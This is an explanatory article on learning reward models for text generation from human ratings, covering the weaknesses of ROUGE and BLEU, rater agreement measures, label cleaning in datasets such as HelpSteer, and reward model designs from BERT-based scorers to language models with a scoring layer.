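# Learning a reward model from human ratings of generated text, without reference answers

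## Reference answers, fixed metrics and the idea of a learned reward

A reward model is a neural network that takes an input, such as a news article, and a machine-generated text based on it, such as a summary, and predicts how people would rate that text. Developers fit the network to human judgements and can then use its predictions to train a text generator, including on inputs for which nobody has written an example answer. Researchers in summarisation and machine translation worked out much of the method between about 2018 and 2020 because they were dissatisfied with training generators to copy human-written answers and scoring their output by how many words it shares with those answers. Developers of chat assistants still train with versions of the method.

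### Training on references

A human-written answer to an input is a reference: the summary an editor wrote for an article, say, or a professional's translation of a sentence. In the standard procedure a generator learns to predict the reference one word at a time. It receives the input x and the opening words of the reference, gives a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and training adjusts its parameters so that the word that really comes next becomes more probable. For a reference of T words the loss, which the field calls cross-entropy, is

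$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},x)$$

This works well enough that nearly every system still begins with it. But Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* that the generator is trained only to continue from correct words, while in use it has to continue from its own. After one early mistake, it is continuing from text unlike any it was trained on, and the errors accumulate. The paper called this exposure bias. An obvious fix is to feed the generator some of its own words during training and keep the reference as the target, but the target may then no longer fit what the generator has written. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the generator has written "I took a walk", the target for the next word is "walk" again. The loss also scores one word at a time, whereas readers judge the whole text,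 and it counts a good alternative wording as a string of mistakes.

Reinforcement learning doesn't use a word-by-word target. The generator writes a complete text, a scoring function gives that text a number, and training makes high-scoring texts more probable. The generator is called the agent, each word is an action, and the score is the reward. The policy is the set of probabilities with which the generator picks words, though many papers call the generator itself "the policy". The goal of training is to maximise the expected reward, which is the average of r(x,y) over the outputs y that the generator would write for x. Ranzato and colleagues used an old algorithm, REINFORCE, that estimates this from samples. It draws one text, compares its reward with an estimate of the expected reward, and raises the probability of the words in that text if the reward was higher or lowers it if the reward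 was lower. The reward function doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can be any function that returns a number.

The main difficulty is the size of the search space. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows between 10^40 and 10^120 sentences of 10 to 30 words, and a generator that started by choosing words at random would almost never produce one worth rewarding. Ranzato and colleagues therefore trained on references first and gradually switched to reinforcement learning. They used ROUGE and BLEU as rewards because their field already evaluated its systems with these scores.

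### Counting shared words

ROUGE and BLEU are fixed metrics, formulas that score a text by its similarity to a reference, with nothing fitted to human ratings. Both count n-grams, runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-N, the usual choice in summarisation, is in its basic form the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the output. Many papers report a version that combines this with the share of the output's n-grams that occur in the reference. BLEU, the usual choice in translation, uses only this second share. It computes the share for n = 1, 2, 3 and 4, takes the geometric mean, and multiplies it by a penalty of e^(1−r/c) if the output's length c is less than the reference's length r. Without the penalty, a system could score well by writing only four words that are likely to appear in sequence in the reference.

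Suppose the reference is "The minister will not attend the meeting on Friday", and two systems produce the sentences below. The scores ignore capitals and punctuation.

| Output | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minister will attend the meeting on Friday | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| The minister is going to miss the talks on Friday | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0 |

The upper sentence reverses the reference's meaning but scores higher on every measure, because it lacks only one of the reference's nine words. The lower sentence is a fair paraphrase, but it shares no run of three words with the reference, and a single zero makes the geometric mean zero. Software for scoring single sentences usually replaces that zero with a small positive number, but the upper sentence still scores higher.

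Cases like this also occur in real evaluations. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn's *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* compares two translations of an Arabic sentence about an Iranian official who was boycotting a conference. One was garbled and never conveyed the boycott, but it matched 27 single words and 20 word pairs in the references. Two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy. The other had the facts right, with "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott". It matched only 24 words and 19 pairs, but the judges gave it 5 and 4. The evaluation used four references per sentence, which should have helped with synonyms. BLEU also barely measures word order beyond short runs of words. For one 18-token translation, Callison-Burch and colleagues counted at least 40,320 rearrangements, most of them gibberish, that would score no worse than the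 original.

### Single outputs and whole systems

Researchers test how well a metric agrees with people by collecting human ratings of some texts and correlating them with the metric's scores. Pearson's correlation, r, measures how close the points lie to a straight line. It is the covariance of the ratings and scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, and it ranges from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Spearman's correlation, ρ, is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks, so it measures only how well the two orderings agree. If people rate five texts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and a metric scores them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, then ρ is 1 because the orderings match, but r is 0.91 because the last score is well above the line through the other four.

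The correlation between automatic metrics and human ratings can be computed at output level, where each data point is a single text, or at system level, where each point is a system's scores averaged over hundreds or thousands of inputs. *Human vs Automatic Metrics* (2018) showed that this choice strongly affects the result, with low correlation for single sentences. *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (2017) likewise judged the metrics reasonable indicators for systems but unreliable for sentences.

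An example shows how both can be true. Suppose system A is better than system B by 0.02 on the metric's scale, and chance differences in word choice shift the score of any single output by about 0.10 (one standard deviation). On a single document, A then outscores B only about 56% of the time. Averaging over 1,000 documents reduces the standard deviation of the difference between their scores from 0.14 to 0.0045, so A will almost certainly have the higher average.

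Averaging removes random error, though, not bias. In the 2005 evaluation that Callison-Burch and colleagues studied, one entry ranked first with human judges but sixth by BLEU. English speakers had produced it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result, so its wording differed from that of the six fully automatic systems. BLEU accounted for 14% of the variance in the systems' adequacy ratings with this entry included and 87% without it. So even at the system level, the close agreement with human ratings holds mainly among systems of a similar kind.

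In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a text for one article, and the reward for that text determines whether its words become more or less probable. Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, argued that ROUGE "severely misleads" summarisers because training relies on these single scores, and ROUGE can hardly distinguish good summaries of an article from mediocre ones. Its correlation with human ratings of single summaries is only about 0.3. Having just one reference per article, as in most large summarisation datasets, makes this worse. Random errors in the reward mostly slow training, since they tend to cancel over many updates, but systematic errors, such as a bias towards longer texts, do not cancel, and the generator can learn them. In translation, too, the survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) cites a 2016 report of BLEU gains from reinforcement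 learning that human evaluation did not confirm.

Fixed metrics are still used as rewards, and recent results are better than the older literature would suggest. *BLEUBERI* (2025) used BLEU against reference responses to train models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to follow general instructions, and it worked surprisingly well. On a large set of chat conversations, BLEU agreed with human judgements about as often as strong reward models did, though it did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent expressions can look quite different. The references in that comparison came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong language model, which may partly explain the result. Scoring with BLEU was also up to 48 times faster than with a reward model of 8 billion parameters, and *TensorBLEU* (2025) moves the computation onto graphics processors so that it no longer holds up training. These methods still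 need at least one reference for every training input.

### Learning the score from people

The alternative is to learn the scoring function. People rate some outputs, or say which of two they prefer, and a model r(x,y) learns to predict those judgements from the input x and the output y alone. The generator then trains on r, using any available input, with or without a reference. Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki (2025), in *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, use "reference-free" for any score that needs no reference when it is computed. References may still be used elsewhere, most often in the generator's initial training.

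Using human ratings directly as rewards would be simpler, but a generator in training needs far more scores than people can give. A reward model can learn from a small number of ratings and then score new texts itself. Böhm and colleagues fitted theirs to ratings of 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, at a time when the leading supervised summarisers learned from about 287,000 article-reference pairs. Rating a text is also less work than writing one, and for some tasks, such as open conversation, it is hard to say what the reference should be because a remark has many decent replies. However, Ito and colleagues note that large numbers of good human judgements are also expensive.

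One of the three lines of work that led to learned rewards was in summarisation, where researchers used hand-made features to fit scoring functions to human judgements. *Objective Function Learning to Match Human Judgements for Optimization-Based Summarization* (Peyrard and Gurevych, 2018) is an example. Typical features were a summary's ROUGE score or the difference between its word frequencies and the article's. Böhm and colleagues report that, without the features that needed references, scorers of this type agreed with human judgements less well than plain ROUGE did.

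In machine translation, researchers studied learning from "bandit" feedback, where the learner gets a score only for the one translation it proposes. Early studies simulated the human rater. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Learning from Partial Feedback in Statistical Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Riezler and Urvoy, 2016) computed BLEU against references hidden from the algorithm and gave it only the resulting score. *Bandit Structured Prediction for Neural Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (2017) applied the idea to neural networks, and *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback* (2017) tested how well learning worked when the scores imitated those of expert and non-expert raters. Real ratings proved harder to learn from. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence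 Reinforcement Learning*, describe a first attempt in e-commerce, which used 148,000 star ratings that users had given to translated product titles. The results were disappointing, and unreliable ratings were the suspected cause. Kreutzer and colleagues instead recruited university students fluent in both languages to judge 800 translations, trained a reward model on the judgements and used it to improve a translation system.

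The third line of work did not involve language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot, and asked which clip was better. A network learned a reward from the answers while the agent trained on that reward. People had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. About an hour of their time was enough to teach it a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for that by hand.

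A learned score that is good for training need not be good for evaluation. According to Böhm and colleagues, an evaluation metric should rank texts correctly at every level of quality and cope with different kinds of text and genres, whereas a reward can serve a single task and mainly needs to separate the best outputs from the mediocre and bad ones. If only one of five summaries of an article is good, a scorer that swaps the top two and orders the rest correctly has a Spearman correlation of 0.9 with human judgement, yet it steers the generator towards a bad summary. A scorer that puts the good one first and the other four in reverse order has a correlation of 0, yet it steers the generator towards the good summary. This is an extreme case, and a generator that cannot yet write anything good does need a reward that tells bad from slightly less bad. Still, correlation alone is a poor guide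 to a reward's usefulness. Böhm and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the summaries that a scorer picked out as good really were good, and how many of the good ones it found. They called a summary good if its average human rating was at least 0.5 on a scale from −1 to 1 and it ranked among the top two of the five for its article.

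## Collecting human ratings and measuring how reliable they are

The human ratings in Böhm and colleagues' experiments came from *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018), which tested whether fixed metrics could make human evaluation cheaper. For each of the 500 news articles, crowd workers scored four system-generated summaries and the reference summary for fluency, redundancy and overall quality on a three-point scale. Böhm and colleagues used each summary's average overall score as the target for their reward model. They report five raters per summary, though Chaganty and colleagues mention only two or three.

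### What raters see and answer

A reward model can learn only from the judgments that the rating question elicits. Chaganty and colleagues asked workers about the language of these summaries and left the choice of content to future work. The task did not require workers to check a summary against the article, so a fluent summary with the facts wrong could earn full marks. Scores varied more between raters on a five-point scale than on the three-point one. Workers also had to edit the summary to remove any fault they marked, which reduced careless work and the variation in scores.

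In Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study, students saw a German sentence and an English translation and rated the translation from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). A second group saw two translations of the sentence and chose the better one or "no preference". Neither group saw a reference, because someone using a translation system wouldn't have one. Showing raters a reference can change their judgements substantially. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites a finding that reference-based metrics generally correlate better with ratings from people who saw the reference, and can even correlate negatively with ratings from people who didn't.

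Nvidia has released some of the best-documented public rating data for chat assistants. For *HelpSteer* (2023), raters had to take a test on 35 sample answers before scoring answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each answer had only one rater. In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) used at least three raters per answer, and added two more if the helpfulness scores differed by more than two points. Raters scored two answers to the same prompt one after the other, which helped them score the two consistently.

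*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) then added a direct comparison. After rating both answers, the rater chose one of six statements, from "Response 1 is much better" (−3) through "slightly better" either way (−1 or 1) to "Response 2 is much better" (3). The rater could also say that neither answer was valid, but could not choose a tie, because the researchers wanted raters to look for small differences.

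### Measures of agreement

A single rating depends partly on the text and partly on the rater. For overall summary quality, Chaganty and colleagues estimated that the variance of the summaries' true scores (the averages that infinitely many raters would give) and the variance of individual raters around those scores were both 0.28. So half of the variation in single ratings came from the raters. If their errors are independent, averaging over k raters divides the rater variance by k, and the summaries then account for k/(k+1) of the total variance, or 75% with three raters and 83% with five. Because of the remaining rater variance, even a reward model that predicted the true scores perfectly would have a Pearson correlation of √(1/2) = 0.71 with single ratings and √(5/6) = 0.91 with averages of five.

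Most studies report reliability with a coefficient that corrects for chance. Krippendorff's alpha is

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same output, and D_e is the average disagreement between any two ratings in the data, whichever outputs they belong to. For numerical scales, the disagreement between two ratings is their squared difference. Alpha is 1 if raters always agree and 0 if ratings of the same output differ as much as ratings picked at random. It works with any number of raters and with gaps in the data.

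Suppose a strict rater gives three translations 1, 2 and 3, and a lenient rater gives the same translations 3, 4 and 5. The two ratings of each translation differ by 2, so D_o is 4. The average squared difference over all pairs of the six ratings is also 4, so alpha is 0, even though the raters rank the translations in the same order. Standardising corrects this by subtracting each rater's average and dividing by that rater's standard deviation. Both sets of ratings become −1, 0 and 1, and alpha rises to 1.

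Cohen's kappa compares two raters at a time. Its weighted form is

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij} E_{ij}}$$

Here O_ij is the share of outputs to which one rater gave i and the other j, and E_ij is the share expected if the two raters scored independently, with each giving every score as often as they actually did. With quadratic weights, w_ij = (i − j)², a gap of four points counts sixteen times as much as a gap of one. Kappa calculates the chance term from each rater's own score frequencies, so the strict and lenient raters have a kappa of 0.25, although their alpha was 0. Wang and colleagues chose weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 because few of its roughly 1,000 raters had judged the same sets of answers.

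Reliability coefficients from different datasets are hard to compare. If all the outputs in a dataset are about equally good, the disagreement expected by chance is small, so even slight differences between raters give a low coefficient.

### Ratings and preferences in the 2018 translation study

Kreutzer and colleagues tested the common belief that people find it easier to compare two things than to score one. They used 800 translations of sentences from TED talks, arranged in 400 pairs. Each pair had one translation from a general system and one from a system adapted to TED talks. Sixteen students rated the translations one at a time, and 14 others judged the pairs. The researchers repeated 100 of the pairs (200 single translations) later in the questionnaire, so they could also measure how well each student agreed with their own earlier answers.

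| Judgements | Alpha between raters | Average alpha of raters with themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 5-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Ratings, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Standardised, 8 most consistent raters | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Standardised, most disputed translations removed | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Preferences | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Preferences, 5 most consistent raters | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| Preferences, most disputed pairs removed | 0.35 | 0.57 |

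Before any cleaning, ratings and preferences were about equally reliable, though neither was very reliable. Students repeated their own preferences somewhat more consistently than their ratings, but with so few people the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.16). Standardising the ratings significantly improved agreement on them. Preferences have no equivalent step, since a choice between two translations doesn't show whether the rater is strict.

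The largest gains came from dropping raters who contradicted themselves. Kreutzer and colleagues kept raters whose alpha with themselves was at least 0.49 for ratings (8 of 16 raters) and 0.66 for preferences (5 of 14). A later overview, *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence, 2020), uses the resulting alphas between raters, 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for preferences, as evidence that ratings are more reliable. (It attributes the 0.39 to removing disputed pairs, but the original study reports 0.35 for that step.) That conclusion is too strong because the two groups were small and selected with different cut-offs.

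The eight remaining raters agreed with each other (0.51) almost as well as with themselves (0.55), so most of their disagreement probably came from inconsistency rather than lasting differences of opinion. The five who judged pairs agreed with themselves (0.73) much more than with each other (0.39), which suggests they had stable but different tastes.

The most disputed items show what made the tasks hard. One translation rendered the first of two German source sentences correctly but omitted the second, and raters disagreed widely about how much the omission should lower the rating. One of the most disputed pairs consisted of two sentences that were identical except that one said "the people something" and the other said "people anything".

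### Star ratings from shoppers

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used ratings from eBay shoppers who, unlike the students, had no instructions and no single task. On eBay's Spanish site, a visitor who moved the mouse over a translated product title saw the English original and five stars for rating the translation. The 148,000 star ratings in the disappointing e-commerce attempt came from these visitors and covered 69,412 titles. Half of the titles had five stars, and about two thirds had only one rating.

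Three bilingual experts rated 1,000 of the titles again. Their average ratings had no correlation with the shoppers' (Spearman's ρ = −0.05). The experts also barely agreed with each other (Fleiss' kappa = 0.12), though this version of kappa treats ratings of 4 and 5 as the same amount of disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5. Shoppers may have been rating the product, its picture or their purchase instead of the title. They gave one title for bean seeds an average of 1.0, while the experts gave it 4.66.

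Training on the stars changed the translation system's BLEU score from 28.4 to 28.2, and training on randomly reassigned stars gave the same result. A reward model did no better. Its predictions correlated at only 0.12 with shoppers' ratings of other titles, and it greatly overrated translations with serious faults.

Shoppers' searches were more useful. The researchers collected 164,065 cases in which someone typed a Spanish query and clicked on a translated title, and they rewarded the system for using the query's words. BLEU rose to 34.5. Most of that gain came from training on product titles at all, since treating the same translations as references gave 34.4. But the share of query words that appeared in the translations rose from 63% to 68%.

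### Cleaning the labels

For HelpSteer2, Nvidia's researchers had several people rate each answer and filtered the ratings heavily. Agreement between raters on helpfulness, measured by kappa, began at 0.465. Clearer guidelines, human reviews, removing distrusted raters and keeping only the three closest ratings per answer raised it to 0.706. Dropping answers on which those three ratings still differed by more than two points raised it to 0.791. By then the vendor and the researchers had excluded about half of the annotations.

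HelpSteer2-Preference followed similar rules:

| Step | What the researchers discarded | Kappa afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Raw preferences | "Neither valid" answers | 0.489 |
| Keep the three closest labels, if they span at most two points | Outlying labels and 10% of tasks | 0.843 |
| Average the three labels and round | The 22% of pairs that came out at 0 | 0.878 |

This left 7,118 pairs. Labels of −3, −1, 2 and 3 fail the second step because the three closest labels still span four points. Labels of −1, −1 and 1 fail the third step, although two of the three raters preferred the same answer.

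The final kappa is weak evidence of reliability because the filter selects for agreement. If three raters picked among the six statements at random, their labels would span at most two points on 28% of tasks, and kappa on those tasks alone would be 0.83. Removing the averages that round to 0 would raise it to 0.86. The raw kappa of 0.489 shows that the real raters were not guessing, and it is a better measure of how much they agreed.

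Wang and colleagues also compared the preferences with the earlier ratings. When two answers had the same helpfulness rating, raters still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The researchers concluded that preferences capture differences too fine for a five-point scale. That is plausible, but chance must account for part of the figure, because raters could not choose a tie and the researchers removed outlying labels before counting. Three people choosing at random between the two "slightly better" statements would all agree 25% of the time. Among five people, at least three would always agree, so removing outlying labels can make random choices look consistent.

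### Noise or real disagreement

Filtering is harmless if disagreement comes mostly from carelessness, and some of it does. In a 2020 OpenAI project, researchers comparing summaries agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, where guessing would give 50%. After discussion they agreed on about 95%, although people can also give up a reasonable minority view during discussion.

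Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used that project's data to test how filtering comparisons by rater agreement affects a reward model. In that data, 22 raters split evenly on one pair of summaries, and all 22 preferred the same summary in another pair. They trained four models on 2,000 comparisons each, selected for the highest agreement, the lowest agreement, a range of agreement levels, or at random. The model trained on the range was the most accurate on new comparisons, and the one trained on the lowest agreement was the least accurate. Near-unanimous pairs tend to be easy to judge, so training only on them gives a model few examples of fine distinctions.

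The selection also changed what the models rewarded. The model trained on a spread had a rank correlation of 0.74 with expert ratings of how well summaries chose the important content, and the high-agreement model had 0.51. For factual consistency, the correlations were 0.35 and 0.75, respectively.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that complex or ambiguous prompts bring more disagreement, so discarding disputed pairs removes more of these prompts. Dropping inconsistent raters can also shift the results. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues did this with data on harmful content in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that many answers are not preferences, because people will answer even when they have no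 opinion.

It therefore matters whether a filter targets raters who contradict themselves or raters who disagree with others. If someone gives the same translation a 2 and later a 4, at least one of those ratings is unreliable. Someone who steadily disagrees with the other raters may be careless or have different standards, and a rule that keeps the three closest labels does not distinguish between the two. Repeating some items, as Kreutzer and colleagues did, is one way to check.

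Some recent papers keep the disagreement between raters in the data. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for publishing every rater's label, but concedes that errors are hard to separate from real differences. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) turns the labels for each pair into a proportion, so a two-to-one vote becomes a target of 0.67 instead of a plain win. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes only labels that contradict themselves and models the rest as a range of opinion.

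### Specialist raters and users' replies

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept the six graded statements and most of the cleaning rules but used different raters. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged 40,476 pairs. Raters of science questions needed a relevant degree, raters of code needed experience as software engineers, and raters of the 13 languages other than English had to be fluent. They could search the web but not use language models. The release includes pairs with an average of 0, but the researchers left these out of training. Kappa after cleaning was 0.890, though the earlier doubt applies to this figure too.

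The strength of preferences varied with the vendor that supplied the raters. One vendor's raters mostly called an answer "better", while the other's more often chose "slightly better". The researchers suggest that the vendors may have trained their raters differently, or that the second vendor's prompts were easier. A reward model that uses the strength of preferences could learn the raters' habits along with real differences in quality.

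Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, inferred labels from chatbot users' next messages instead of recruiting raters. A language model sorted these replies into five levels, from rejection to satisfaction. In a sample of 10,000 replies, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% were positive, so the researchers also counted relevant follow-up questions as a mild sign of approval. After discarding unclear cases, they had about 186,000 labelled answers. They fitted a reward model to these using ordinal regression, which takes the order of the levels into account.

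These labels have the same weakness as the shoppers' stars, since a user may complain for reasons unrelated to quality. But a user who complains in writing can give the reason. Users often objected when the chatbot had rightly refused a harmful request, and the researchers used the language model to find and correct 572 such labels. The corrections raised the share of test cases in which the smaller of their two reward models rightly scored a refusal higher from 29% to 90%. But its accuracy on harmless requests, where the helpful answer should win, fell from 97% to 72%.

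## What the reward model reads and how it produces a score

A reward model takes two texts, the input x and the output y, and produces a single number. It needs the input because a fluent output can still misreport the input. Böhm and colleagues give the example of a news article about the boxers Mayweather and Pacquiao, in which Pacquiao promised to be on time. A generated summary read "Mayweather has promised to be on time for the fight", an error that a reader can detect only by comparing the summary with the article.

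The input depends on the task. Ito and colleagues list the source text in translation, the documents in summarisation, the conversation so far in dialogue, and a table or graph when a system describes data in words. The output has to follow the input more closely in some tasks than in others. A translation should express the same content and a summary the most important content, but a story should contain new material. Even a summary that agrees with its source can be wordy, repetitive or incoherent.

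A reward model that is given the input may still not learn to check the output against it, especially if the raters didn't have to make that check. Raters didn't have to make it for the summaries Böhm and colleagues used for training.

### The 2019 summary reward

Böhm and colleagues built their best reward model on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. In the large version, each vector has 1,024 numbers. BERT also places a marker before the text, and the marker's vector can represent the whole text.

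BERT first reads the article and then, separately, the summary. It can take only 512 tokens at a time, so for longer texts the researchers moved a window along in steps of 128 tokens. They joined the article's vector e_x and the summary's vector e_y end to end and passed the resulting 2,048 numbers to a small network:

$$r(x,y) = v^\top \max(0,\; W[e_x; e_y] + b) + c$$

The network has 1,024 hidden units. Each one computes a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers and replaces a negative result with zero. The reward is a weighted sum of the units' outputs. Training on the human ratings sets W, b, v and c, about 2.1 million numbers in all. The researchers left BERT frozen because they had only 2,500 rated summaries and adjusting BERT over all those windows would have taken a lot of computing power.

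The weakness of this design is that BERT compresses the article into a fixed vector without using the summary. The small network then compares that vector with the summary's, but the article's vector may no longer record which boxer made the promise.

For their alternative, SimRed, the researchers wrote the comparison into the formula. It rewards similarity to the article and penalises redundancy within the summary:

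$$r(x,y)=\alpha S-(1-\alpha)R, \qquad S=\frac{1}{MN}\sum_{i,j}\cos(s_i,d_j), \qquad R=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{k<l}\cos^2(s_k,s_l)$$

The vectors s_1 to s_N represent the summary's sentences and d_1 to d_M the article's. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. S is the average cosine between summary and article sentences, and R is the average squared cosine between sentences within the summary. Böhm and colleagues set α to 0.85. Suppose a summary has two sentences whose cosines with the article's sentences average 0.4 and whose cosine with each other is 0.5. The reward is 0.85 × 0.4 − 0.15 × 0.5² ≈ 0.30. If the second sentence repeated the first and S stayed at 0.4, R would be 1 and the reward would fall to 0.34 − 0.15 = 0.19.

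SimRed has less to learn from the ratings because it trains only one layer on top of the frozen BERT vectors. It is also easy to see whether a low score comes from poor coverage or from repetition. But its design assumes that quality consists only of good coverage and little repetition. Averaging over every sentence in the article can also favour a vague sentence that slightly resembles all of them over a precise one that states the main point. Swapping the boxers' names would probably barely change the cosines. SimRed's scores agreed less well with human ratings than those of the network that used the joined BERT vectors.

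### A language model with a scoring layer

Most current reward models start from a language model of the kind used in chatbots. It reads the prompt and the answer as one continuous text. At each layer, it recomputes every token's vector from that token and the ones before it, so the tokens of the answer can draw on the exact words of the prompt and not just on one vector that summarises them. Only the last token comes after everything else, so only its vector can reflect the whole text. A linear layer turns this vector, h_T, into the score:

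$$r(x,y) = w^\top h_T + b$$

For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, Meta's 70-billion-parameter language model, and took the score from the token that ends the response. The added layer is small because h_T has 8,192 numbers in this model. Scoring an answer takes about as much computation as generating one token from the same text, because the model processes the text once and generates nothing.

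Developers now usually train the language model along with the new layer. In *Poolwise*, for example, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) updated all the weights of models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. They also found that the scores of released reward models depend heavily on which token the score is read from. An answer normally scores much lower when it follows the wrong prompt, but in four of the five models that use an end marker, leaving out the marker shrank this penalty by 1.4 to 3.0 standard deviations of the model's usual scores.

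Starting from a language model also gives the reward model factual knowledge that no rater supplied. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a reward model based on Qwen3-32B, trained so that its score is meaningful after every token. When it scored answers to a question about the capital of Italy, without a reference answer, it gave the highest score to "Rome" alone. For "It is Rome", the score dipped during the first words and rose sharply at "Rome". Adding that Rome is also known as "The City of Love" lowered the score.

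### How much the score depends on the input

To test whether reward models use the prompt, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski paired answers with prompts that belonged to other answers. The true prompt gave the highest score 94% to 97% of the time. When they replaced every answer with the same polite stock reply, the true prompt beat four random ones only about 20% of the time, the rate expected by chance, so the models were responding to the match between prompt and answer. Earlier turns of a conversation also affect the score. Keeping only the last user message moved the final answer's score by 0.57 to 1.08 standard deviations in all seventeen models they tried.

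In mathematics, by contrast, scores changed little when Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, deleted the question and left only the worked solution. When a reward model picked the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy was 66.5% with the question and 66.1% without it, compared with 64.4% when the generator wrote a single solution. These models learned from labels of correct and incorrect work, not from human ratings, and a worked solution often repeats enough of the problem to make the question unnecessary. A wrong question changed the scores more than a missing one, and on some tests changing the numbers in the question had the largest effect. This suggests that the models detect contradictions between question and solution but can often do without the question.

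Some researchers try to train the reward model so that its score depends more on the prompt. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) treats the vector of an answer as the sum of two parts, one that reflects what the prompt asks for and one unrelated to the prompt. Its training method pushes the reward model to rely on the first part.

In *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference*, Wang, Brahman and colleagues (2026) have a language model read only the answer and guess the instruction that produced it. The reward is the word overlap between the guess and the real instruction. This is close to ROUGE, with the instruction in place of the reference. The method needs no human ratings and detects off-topic answers. But it can't handle one-word answers, which contain too little to guess from, or refusals, which are sometimes the right response.

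### One score for each attribute

If people have rated several attributes, the output layer can have a separate set of weights for each: r_k = w_k·h_T + b_k. A model trained on the HelpSteer data, for example, could produce five scores, including helpfulness and verbosity. The extra outputs add almost no computation, and developers can use them to see why an answer scored badly. Collecting the ratings takes more work, since raters have to judge every attribute.

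Training a generator still requires one number, so developers have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose one answer has a helpfulness of 3.5 and a verbosity of 3, and another has 3.3 and 1.5. If only helpfulness counts, the first answer ranks higher. If developers subtract 0.2 points for each point of verbosity, the second ranks higher, with 3.0 against 2.9.

A combined score can behave quite differently from its parts. ArmoRM, a released reward model with 8 billion parameters, produces a helpfulness score and a combined score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that differences between prompts, rather than between answers to the same prompt, accounted for 51% of the variation in the helpfulness score and 81% in the combined score. A wrong prompt lowered the helpfulness score by 3.6 standard deviations and the combined score by 2.3.

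### Translation scorers that can use a reference

In machine translation, scoring a translation from the source text alone is called quality estimation. COMET, a widely used scorer, computes vectors for the source, the translation and a reference, combines them, and predicts a human rating. Its variant COMET-QE leaves out the reference. Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, trained a single model at Google that works with or without a reference. Its input is a single text with labelled parts. In their example, the parts are a Czech sentence, a British English reference with the word "draught", a translation with the spelling "draft", and the type of score to predict.

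The language labels help the model recognise when words should stay untranslated or when two dialects differ only slightly. The score type determines which human scale the model imitates. One scale, MQM, adds up the errors that professional translators mark, with 1 point for a minor error and generally 5 for a major one. Another, ESA, uses an overall rating from 0 to 100. The researchers adapted Gemma 3, a language model with 12 billion parameters, so that every token can draw on the tokens after it as well as those before it. The model averages the vectors of all the tokens and passes the result to the output layer. The researchers also added artificial bad examples to the training data, including fluent translations unrelated to the source.

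A hybrid model is convenient when only some texts have references, but it was slightly less accurate than a version that always received a reference.

Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, combined two scorers that take only the source and the translation as input. Half of the reward comes from COMET-Kiwi, which learned from human ratings. The other half is the cosine between the two sentences' vectors from LaBSE, a model that places sentences with the same meaning close together, whatever their language. They added LaBSE to catch fluent translations that change the meaning. Over 5,060 translations, the two scores had a correlation of only 0.53, so each contributed information that the other lacked. The generator trained without references, but both scorers had learned from large collections of translated text.

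### Writing a critique before the score

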